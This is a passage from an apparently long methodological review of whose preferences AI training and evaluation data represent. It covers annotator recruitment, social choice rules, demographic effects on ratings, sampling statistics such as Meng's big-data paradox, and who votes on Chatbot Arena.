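The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" lists other people who influenced the result. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the model learned to do what customers asked for. Customers' interests can differ from those of their users, for example if a customer wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. The customers were also not typical of people who might use a language model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list, and the first entries on it came from OpenAI employees. The researchers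 did not claim that they, the contractors or the customers were the right source of preferences.

They did test whether the results depended on these particular contractors. OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies without giving them the screening test, and this group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. In another test, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time to predict annotators' choices. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The preferences were therefore not peculiar to a few individuals. But everyone in both tests worked for the same two companies, so neither test shows what other people would prefer.

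The screened contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time and the unscreened ones about 77%. Screening for agreement with the researchers evidently did not make contractors agree more with each other, although the two groups may have judged different material. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it couldn't tell which prompts divided people. That would have been a serious loss if it had wanted to know what a community thinks.

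Even when a company records disagreement, training can remove it. InstructGPT's reward model gave each answer a score, and the difference between two scores represented the log odds that an annotator would prefer one to the other. If 60% prefer answer A to answer B, the difference should be

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The reward model has then kept the 60–40 split. But the last stage of training pushes the main model toward higher scores, so the main model may give answer A nearly every time. Coyne's advice to keep the percentages has to apply to that stage too.

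In the same year, by contrast, Anthropic let its annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them for agreement, as Coyne describes it. The company hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, an approach that treats annotators as a source of evidence. But it also ran a chat channel about hard cases, which probably let some of its own views influence the annotations.

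### Users, people affected, citizens or humanity

A company that wants its annotators to stand for the public has to say which public. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw on social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, they start with everyone the system will affect, whom they call the stakeholder population.

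If a developer can't ask all the stakeholders, Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking a smaller group whose feedback would produce roughly the same model. This standard is more useful than matching the population on age or sex because it concerns the effect on the model. However, the developer can't check it directly, since nobody knows what model everyone's feedback would have produced. The developer could look for this group using stratified sampling or the methods used for citizens' assemblies. It could also let stakeholders elect representatives, or delegate to someone they trust, who could delegate in turn. Small children and animals are stakeholders too, and would need someone to speak for them.

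Users are easier to find than stakeholders, but as with police face-recognition searches, they may not be the people with the most to lose.

For political questions, the citizens of one country may be the natural population, because they already make laws together. But a model usually serves many countries, and a panel of Americans has no obvious right to decide how it should talk about Kashmir. Sampling from all of humanity would avoid favouring one country, but a proportional sample of 1,000 people would include nearly 180 Indians and only about three Sri Lankans. A sample that size could estimate the world's average opinion, but it would include too few people from most countries to show much about opinion there.

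The best choice of annotators depends on the claim. A company that says users prefer its model should ask users, and one that says its model is safe should ask the people the model might harm. A company that says the public has approved a rule should ask the people the rule will apply to.

Researchers also have to reach these people, and each method reaches a different group. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) compares users, people who take part in studies or polls, and people who come forward to report a problem.

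To learn about users, Dai and colleagues studied posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counts 89,346 people who posted there, an average of 1.53 times each. Only 32 people posted more than 50 times, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters, so a few enthusiasts didn't dominate the forum. But the people who posted may still not have been typical of ChatGPT's users, most of whom have never written about it on Reddit.

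Researchers who run a study can ask people why they used a chatbot and what happened afterwards, which posts and chat logs often don't show. But they see less of how people behave when nobody is studying them. Dai notes that a typical academic study on Prolific pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that attendees at a conference Dai organised in August 2026 were unsure how this affects who takes part in studies.

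Polls have similar problems, but Dai thinks they are still useful for detecting broad differences in mood. At the same conference, the computer scientist Emma Pierson presented polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company could truthfully report either that people welcome AI or that they dislike it, depending on whom it polled.

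*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets anyone who has had a bad experience report it, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. People with no complaint have little reason to report, so those who do are a poor sample of users. But they choose what to report, so they can raise problems no researcher thought to ask about. If 300 people report that a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking their medicine, the company can't infer how often this happens, but it has good reason to investigate.

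### How many people, and on how many questions?

A model has to respond to far more questions than any annotator could consider. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) therefore treats the sample as a set of pairs of one person and one issue, such as whether a model should answer a certain medical question. The developer draws issues at random, with important ones more likely to come up, and collects the opinion of a random member of the population on each. It then chooses, from the models it could build, the one that agrees with the most of these opinions.

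The danger, as with an overused benchmark, is that the chosen model fits the sample better than the population. Qiu limits this error with a standard result from machine-learning theory. For yes-or-no issues, a model's agreement with the sample will be within ε of its agreement with the population, for every available model at once and with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of pairs n satisfies

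n ≥ (c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of available models is. It is the largest number of issues on which those models could give every possible combination of answers. The value of d is 1 if a company can only choose between a strict model and a lenient one, but it would be 1,000 if the company could set the model's answer to each of 1,000 questions separately, and the company would then need far more opinions. Halving the error ε takes slightly more than four times as many pairs.

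Qiu doesn't give a value for c, so a company can't use the formula to work out how many people to hire. A standard result for a limited number of models gives a rough idea. To keep the error within 5 percentage points with 95% probability, a company choosing between 10 models needs about 1,200 pairs, and one choosing between 1,000 models needs about 2,100. Comparing more models requires more data because there is a greater chance that at least one mediocre model will look good by luck.

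These guarantees apply only if the pairs are random draws from the right population. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, but the rankings came from a group of about 40 people who were not chosen at random or drawn anew for each prompt. Collecting their rankings on another 33,000 prompts would have taught the model more about their preferences but little about anyone else's.

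The bound also concerns average agreement. Suppose 80% of the population wants one answer to every question and 20% wants the opposite. The best model by Qiu's measure gives the majority's answer every time, and a larger sample only makes that outcome more certain. A company that thinks the minority's answer should sometimes be chosen needs a different rule, and sampling can't determine which rule is fair.

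When there are three or more possible answers, the rule for combining annotators' answers can matter as much as the choice of sample. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Another rule removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is C, and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule compares the options in pairs. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Dropping the narrowest of the three results makes B the winner. All 23 people have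 voted, so sampling doesn't explain why the rules disagree. A reward model can't reproduce these majorities because it gives each option a single score, which rules out a cycle.

Qiu proves that when there are at least three options, no rule for ranking them from a sample of people's preferences can have three desirable properties at once. If everyone prefers A to B, the rule shouldn't rank B above A. Its ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. As the sample grows, the rule should settle on one order for any pair on which the population isn't evenly split. The result extends a theorem about votes in which everyone takes part, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s. Qiu also shows that the problem can persist when the answer to one question limits the answers to others. The framework doesn't cover people who misstate their preferences to get their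 way.

### What outsiders miss

Qiu's framework treats people as interchangeable, so a Norwegian's opinion of a picture of Lahore counts as much as a Pakistani's. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) argues that judgements about a culture need people who know it from the inside. The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye, while a thick one adds that it was a signal to a friend.

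The Google researchers held workshops with 15 people in India, 11 in Pakistan and 11 in Sri Lanka. Local partners helped them choose people who differed in ways that mattered in each country, such as religion, without trying to match national proportions. Participants wrote prompts about their own lives, such as a request for a picture of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. They individually judged the resulting images and then discussed them for about four hours.

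They looked for five kinds of fault. Some images were incorrect, such as those that got the shape of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrong. Others had something missing. One participant pointed out that the pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed a beach. Images could also lack specificity, for instance by showing a sari from the wrong region. Some lacked coherence, such as those that showed people boating at a Sikh temple. Finally, an image could have the wrong connotations. Many Pakistani men have beards, but a set of pictures in which every man had one reminded participants of a Western stereotype.

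An outsider with a photograph of the Lotus Tower could check its shape, but would probably see nothing wrong with the boats. Participants often struggled to explain what was wrong with an image, and said only that it had a certain "vibe". A developer can't easily turn such knowledge into instructions for annotators elsewhere. Being from the right country wasn't always enough either. One Pakistani participant had never heard of the festival of Nauroz being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi, while two others described quite different ways of celebrating it.

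Qadri and colleagues criticise large global surveys mainly because researchers choose the categories before asking anyone. A survey might count women in hijabs as a sign of diversity, but a participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, said that diversity there would include women without them. Collecting more responses wouldn't correct the survey's category. Workshop participants could also argue about what they wanted. Some in Pakistan asked for more modern clothes to counter stereotypes, while others wanted the pictures to keep the stray cats and electricity poles.

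The method is slow, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim that their results apply elsewhere. Thirty-seven participants can't show what share of Pakistanis object to the beards, and the local partners' contacts influenced who took part. Thin methods are better for such questions, and Qadri and colleagues recommend using both kinds. A developer could hold workshops to find out what to ask, then ask those questions of a larger sample from the same country.

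The paper also makes two different claims for insiders. The first is that they notice things others miss, which the examples of the boats and the beards support well. In Coyne's terms, this makes insiders a source of evidence, and for this purpose a varied group is more useful than a proportional one. The second is that communities should have more power to decide how AI systems portray them. For this claim about authority, the selection of participants is a weakness, because other Pakistanis had no part in choosing the 11 people who spoke about Pakistan and might have chosen other people.

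## Annotation studies: how far a rater's background predicts the rating

Researchers can test whether people from different backgrounds judge the same material differently only if they know who their annotators are, and published papers often leave this out. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how papers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles language, describe the people who label their data. The study searched papers published in six major conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation", and found 1,603 papers with 2,667 annotation tasks.

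They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to extract 26 details about each task. To check the model, they coded 41 other papers by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched these agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time.

Researchers said how they had recruited the annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and described the annotators' expertise for 86.5%, but they reported language skills for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. Age, gender and nationality were often missing, though less so in work on subjects such as hate speech. None of the 41 papers coded by hand reported the annotators' politics. Reporting across the whole field is probably worse, since the search favoured papers that emphasise their human annotation. Researchers who used people to evaluate models gave less detail than those who used them to build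 datasets. A checklist that the field introduced in 2022 seems to have made little difference, as reporting was already improving and improved more slowly afterwards.

Ignoring annotators' backgrounds does little harm when everyone would give the same answer, but it matters when people sincerely disagree. Stricter instructions can hide such disagreement without settling it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) mentions a UCLA project whose researchers defined television violence so precisely that their annotators agreed, but ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

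### Race, politics and offensive posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate the same 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five expressed prejudice against Black people, for example by asking why there is no white history month. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to free speech, tradition and race.

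Black participants rated the prejudiced posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. Conservatism and scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted the offensiveness ratings better, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.51. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that is associated with a trait, which is 14% for conservatism and 26% for racist beliefs. The equivalent figure for race is about 1%, and would be only about 2% if half the participants had been Black.

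The correlation between raters' racist beliefs and their ratings is less impressive than it looks, because the two measures partly capture the same attitude. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and anyone who does is unlikely to be troubled by a post complaining about Black History Month. Political views are further removed from the judgement, so their correlation with the ratings is more informative.

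Conservatives found the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did, but they found the swearing more offensive. A panel with too few conservatives would therefore overstate how offensive the public finds the prejudiced posts and understate how offensive it finds the swearing. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected them to.

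They repeated the exercise with 571 posts and 173 raters. Two Black people, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. People who scored high on racist beliefs again gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings, and conservatives now rated the dialect posts as both more offensive and more racist. Software trained on such ratings can reproduce these leanings. On the prejudiced posts, scores from Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with everyone else's. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

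### 350 conversations, 123 raters

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups on any one item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. To ensure coverage, the researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic groups, instead of matching census proportions.

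Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. A third of all verdicts were unsafe and just over 60% were safe. In-house safety experts were much stricter. They disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, and on 30% of all conversations the experts said unsafe while the majority said safe. Whether the raters were wrong depends on whether their job was to apply company policy or to show what the public finds unsafe.

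Some groups agreed among themselves more than others. White raters were the most likely to give the same answer and multiracial raters the least, although Latino raters agreed most on a measure that accounts for chance agreement. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a companion analysis that also includes raters from India, reports that race, gender and age interact, so the effect of age can depend on a rater's race. But dividing the panel by both generation and ethnicity leaves about seven people per group, so one unusual person can noticeably change a group's result.

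Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their published counts imply that they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, so the quality check also changed the panel's gender balance. Some of the 19 were surely careless, but a person who sincerely believes that nothing a chatbot writes can be unsafe would also give all 350 conversations the same label.

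### A sample matched to the census

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, took the opposite approach and used Prolific to recruit a sample of Americans that matched the country on sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains annotations from 1,484 people. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness, and in another, 506 people rated the politeness of office emails. The table gives the average differences between groups, in points on a five-point scale, after allowing for the other traits.

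| Comparison | Offensiveness of comments | Politeness of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Black raters compared with white raters | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| People aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 |

Background mattered even when questions had right answers. On a reading comprehension test, people with a graduate degree scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than people with only a high school education.

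These estimates are less certain than they appear. Pei and Jurgens allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being harsher than others. Their calculation therefore treats 50 ratings from one harsh 62-year-old as 50 separate pieces of evidence about people in their early sixties. Suppose that a fifth of the variation left after allowing for the comments comes from differences in harshness. The standard errors should then be larger by a factor of

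√(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 3.3,

and several of the racial differences could easily be due to chance. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, took 1,000 ratings from the same offensiveness data and found that men gave higher ratings than women, at 1.77 against 1.58. The full dataset shows almost no difference between them.

Another of POPQUORN's findings may be partly an effect of numbers. The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. White raters' averages had a correlation of 0.66 with these scores, while the figure for Black and Asian raters was about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were probably mostly white. But each comment had about nine ratings, of which perhaps six came from white people and one from a Black person, and an average of six ratings contains less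 noise than a single rating. If one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the old scores, and raters agree as weakly as they did in this study (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect), then the average of six people's ratings should have a correlation of about

0.4 × √(6 / (1 + 5 × 0.29)) ≈ 0.63.

That is close to 0.66, and the calculation assumes that white and Black raters have exactly the same views.

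### The ecological fallacy

Even a real difference between groups may predict little about any one member. Inferring what individuals are like from figures about groups is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson described it in 1950. In his example, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants themselves were less likely to be able to read.

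A rater's background can be a weak predictor of the rating. In an invented example, ten younger and ten older people rate a comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive).

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Older people | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |

The averages are 0.3 points apart, about the size of the larger differences in POPQUORN. If we pick one person at random from each group, the older person gives the higher rating 45% of the time, the younger person 32%, and they tie 23% of the time. Guessing the overall average, 2.65, for all 20 people would give a typical error of 1.15 points. Age accounts for less than 2% of the variation, so guessing the average for each person's age group instead would only reduce the typical error to 1.14.

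Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps predict their ratings. Using a dataset of 5,002 Americans who had rated 22,360 social media comments, they trained a program to predict whether each person would call a comment toxic, with a separate component for every rater. A second version added components for groups, such as one shared by all the women, and a third assigned people to those groups at random. The program did no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For women's ratings, it scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. Age, education and sexual orientation did not help significantly either.

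The test is limited because the program had already learned from each person's other ratings, so it may have picked up whatever age or gender contributes without being told either. A company that wants to know how strangers would judge a comment has no earlier ratings from them.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict individual ratings. They combined five datasets, including POPQUORN and DICES, into one called DEMO, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. One version of the model was given only the text. Others were also given the rater's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both. The researchers tested predictions both for people whose ratings were in the training data and for people whose ratings were not.

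With new texts but familiar raters, demographic details improved the predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both together improved them no more than the number alone. With new raters, the demographic details hardly helped.

Demographics helped only with raters who were already in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from raters with a unique combination of traits. If only one person in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal rating habits from it. Demographics brought no consistent improvement for raters who shared their traits with many others.

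This result does not contradict Pei and Jurgens, whose ratings make up part of DEMO, because a difference of 0.3 points between two groups' averages will seldom change the best guess about one person. The result also doesn't show that demographics never help. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographic details predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did.

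### Telling a model to judge as a Black woman would

Some researchers try to obtain a group's ratings without recruiting its members, by telling a language model to judge a text as one of them would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) tested this on 23 open-weight models. It compared the models with each group's ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy in DEMO, using the full spread of ratings as well as the averages.

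Two groups can give the same average rating but differ in the spread of their ratings. Four men rated the offensiveness of one Reddit comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so a model that matched the average would appear to represent both equally well, even though the earth mover's distance between their ratings is one point.

When the models were not told whom to imitate, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Describing a rater to the instruction-tuned models had almost no effect on the average match, because improvements for some groups cancelled out losses for others. The match improved slightly for men and white people, and got worse for women, Asian people and especially Black people. The next table, with values converted to a five-point scale, compares each group's real difference from the average offensiveness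 rating with the change that the description produced in the tuned models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White raters | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Asian raters | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and showed a difference for women that was absent from the human ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that describing the rater prompts a stereotype of who takes offence. On politeness, describing a rater often brought the models' ratings closer to people's, but largely by accident, because the models rated the emails as less polite than people did and nearly any description raised their ratings.

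Small groups also supply fewer ratings per text, which makes their opinions harder to measure and can make a model look worse at matching them. Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by comparing groups with equal numbers of ratings. The tuned models still matched white and college-educated raters best, although the gaps shrank. Tuning may be part of the cause, since the same descriptions improved the match for every group in untuned versions of the models.

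A safer approach is to have a model rate most of the material and correct it with a smaller number of human ratings. Mehrotra and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, collecting more of the human ratings from age groups whose ratings the model predicted badly. When they used the model alone and told it whose ratings to imitate, its roughly 90% confidence intervals for offensiveness contained the group's real average only 13% of the time. With human correction, the intervals contained it 95% of the time. Collecting more ratings from the difficult groups slightly improved the estimates for people over 50, but the average error across age groups was larger than when the human ratings were spread evenly.

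### What this means for choosing a sample

Weak prediction of individuals doesn't by itself make quotas pointless, because a panel's purpose is usually to estimate an average. With two groups, the error from having the wrong proportions is

(share in the sample − share in the population) × difference between the groups' averages.

Suppose Black people make up 13% of a population but 3% of a panel, and everyone else is white. If Black raters rate offensiveness 0.29 points higher than white raters on a five-point scale, as in POPQUORN, the panel's average is too low by 0.1 × 0.29, or about 0.03 points. An error that small would change few decisions. If the groups differed by two points, the error would be 0.2. Matching the census therefore helps only when a trait is both out of proportion in the panel and linked to the judgement.

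Stratifying by a trait also improves precision more when the trait is more closely linked to the ratings. In the invented example with 20 people, age accounted for 1.7% of the variation, so a panel of 100 stratified by age would be about as precise as an unstratified panel of 102. With a trait as closely linked to the ratings as politics was in Sap and colleagues' study, the equivalent unstratified panel would have about 116 people. For racist beliefs the figure would be about 136, but no census records those beliefs, so a company couldn't easily know the right proportions. Politics may be more practical for judgements about offensive language, since polls and elections give some idea of the proportions.

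How much ratings differ between groups also depends on the material. Most Reddit comments don't concern the rater's own group, but Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which raters from groups such as LGBTQ people found content attacking their own group more toxic than other raters did. A company could run a small pilot on the material it plans to test, see which rater traits go with different answers, and base its quotas on those traits.

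### More raters or more items?

A company with money for 1,000 ratings could ask 5 people to rate 200 answers, or 50 people to rate 20. If everyone rates every answer, the uncertainty in the average rating has three sources. Some answers are better than others, some people are harsher than others, and particular people react to particular answers in their own way. With N answers and K people, the variance of the average is

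(variance between answers)/N + (variance between people)/K + (remaining variance)/(N × K).

Suppose the three variances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. The standard error is then 0.21 with 5 people and 200 answers, 0.14 with 20 people and 50 answers, and 0.17 with 50 people and 20 answers. With only 5 people, it stays above 0.2 however many answers they rate. Assigning different answers to different people, as POPQUORN did, is another way to avoid depending on a few harsh or lenient raters.

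Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this trade-off with real ratings. Their method, multi-level bootstrapping, creates many imitation datasets by drawing items and raters at random from an existing one, allowing repeats. For each imitation dataset, they simulated two models. One answered as the human raters would, and the other did too, but with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings a statistical test needed to reliably detect that the first model was better.

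The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depended on how the models were scored. On the DICES conversations, comparing the full spread of ratings took 1,000 ratings, with 100 for each of 10 conversations. Comparing only the majority verdicts took 5,000, with 40 for each of 125 conversations. In a dataset where the same few people had rated comments in batches of 20, comparing majority verdicts took only one rating per comment but required 2,500 comments. A calculation that ignored the batches gave 500, a fifth of the number needed.

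Pandita and colleagues recommend that evaluation designers seriously consider using more raters per item. That is good advice for measuring disagreement, but 10 conversations can't cover what people discuss with chatbots, even if 100 people rate each one. Bootstrapping reuses the people already in the dataset, so it can estimate how much the results would change with other raters of the same kind, but not what a different kind of rater would say.

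### How far the findings reach

All these studies rely on people who chose to do paid or online rating work. If young and old raters resemble each other more than young and old people in general do, the studies will underestimate the effect of age. They could also overestimate it if older raters are unusual for their generation.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Every rater in DEMO lived there, as did everyone in Sap and colleagues' studies. The larger DICES dataset adds raters from India, and D3code, one of the datasets Pandita and colleagues used, has 4,309 raters from 21 countries. Differences between countries could well be larger than differences within one, as the workshops in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka suggested.

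The material is also short, mainly tweets, comments, emails and chatbot conversations of no more than five turns, so it provides little evidence of how people would judge an hour of advice or a long piece of code. Researchers also chose some of it because they expected people to disagree about it. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments for this reason, so the differences they found between groups may be larger than they would be for ordinary comments.

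Researchers can find differences only between the groups they define. DICES puts all Asian Americans in one category and has no category for religion or disability. Analysts also often leave out small groups. Occhipinti and colleagues removed categories with too few ratings, which left two genders and three races, with no results for Hispanic or non-binary raters.

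## Volunteer leaderboards and recruited panels: what a ranking of models represents

Most annotation studies use a few hundred or a few thousand paid raters. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, has collected well over a million votes from volunteers. A larger sample reduces random sampling error, but the *Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million ballots and still predicted the wrong winner of the 1936 US presidential election. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has calculated how much a larger sample helps when people choose whether to take part.

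### Why 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the number of people in the population, n is the number who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and a single respondent is enough. The correlation across the whole population between people's answers and whether they end up in the sample is ρ. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average because selection doesn't depend on what people think. If one model's admirers are more eager to vote than its critics, ρ is above zero.

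The formula holds for any sample, however researchers obtained it, as long as people's recorded answers are true. To see why, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let G be each person's answer. The average of R is the sampled fraction, f = n/N, and the sample average is the population average of R × G divided by f. Its error is therefore the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which equals √((N − n)/n).

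Suppose that 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people, tell a pollster which of two candidates they support. The country is evenly split, so σ is 0.5, and ρ is 0.005. The error is

0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of m people has a standard error of 0.5/√m, which is also 2.5 points when m is about 400. The 2.3 million answers are therefore worth about 400 random ones. The correlation is a realistic one, since Meng estimated a value of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump in a large survey before the 2016 election.

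A correlation of 0.005 arises if 105 of every 10,000 supporters of one candidate answer, compared with 95 of every 10,000 supporters of the other. Such a small difference is hard to notice. In a country ten times as large, the same response rates would produce 23 million answers and the same error of 2.5 points, but the conventional margin of error would be smaller. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Even with 2.3 million answers, the margin is below 0.07 points, so the true figure lies nearly 40 margins away from the estimate.

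If a population is evenly split on a question and one side is about 10% more likely to take part, a volunteer sample measures the split no more accurately than a random sample of about 400 people, whether it has 20,000 volunteers or 20 million.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers can seldom calculate ρ, because they would need to know the true value they are trying to estimate. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) could do so in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. Three online surveys were asking people whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the adults who had.

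| Survey | How it found people | Typical number of answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households with known contact details | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A panel that Ipsos recruits by post from a list of addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

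Both large surveys overestimated how many people had been vaccinated. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey had the widest margins of error, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The large surveys overestimated vaccination even after weighting. The Facebook survey's weights covered age and sex but not education or race. After weighting, people who had not gone beyond high school made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of American adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence explain some of the remaining error, since neither large survey adjusted for them.

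How Ipsos recruited its panel seems to have mattered more than how it weighted the answers. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and sex, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Ipsos also gives tablets and internet access to panel members without a connection at home. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC's figure.

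The Facebook survey's organisers had advised people to use it for comparisons between places and times rather than for single percentages. A leaderboard's defenders could make a similar argument, since a ranking may be right even if every percentage behind it is wrong. But in Bradley and colleagues' ranking of states by vaccination rate for March 2021, the Facebook survey put only about two-thirds of pairs of states in the right order, compared with the half expected by chance. By May, when the rates had changed, it ordered nearly nine pairs in ten correctly.

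### Who votes on Chatbot Arena

In 2023, researchers from Berkeley and other American universities opened Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors type any prompt they like, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The founders hoped that visitors' prompts would reflect how people really use chatbots, and LMArena later said that it had designed the site to have "rotating users" and changing prompts to reduce bias.

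Little is known about who the voters are. Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but gives no proportions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, describes the voters as leaning towards developers, and notes that one released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The public log of votes gives the language of each prompt and a code derived from the voter's network address, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists no field for age, sex or country, so outsiders can't reweight the votes to match any population.

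The mix of voters also changes. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. A model that was unusually good at Russian could have risen in the overall ranking over this period without improving.

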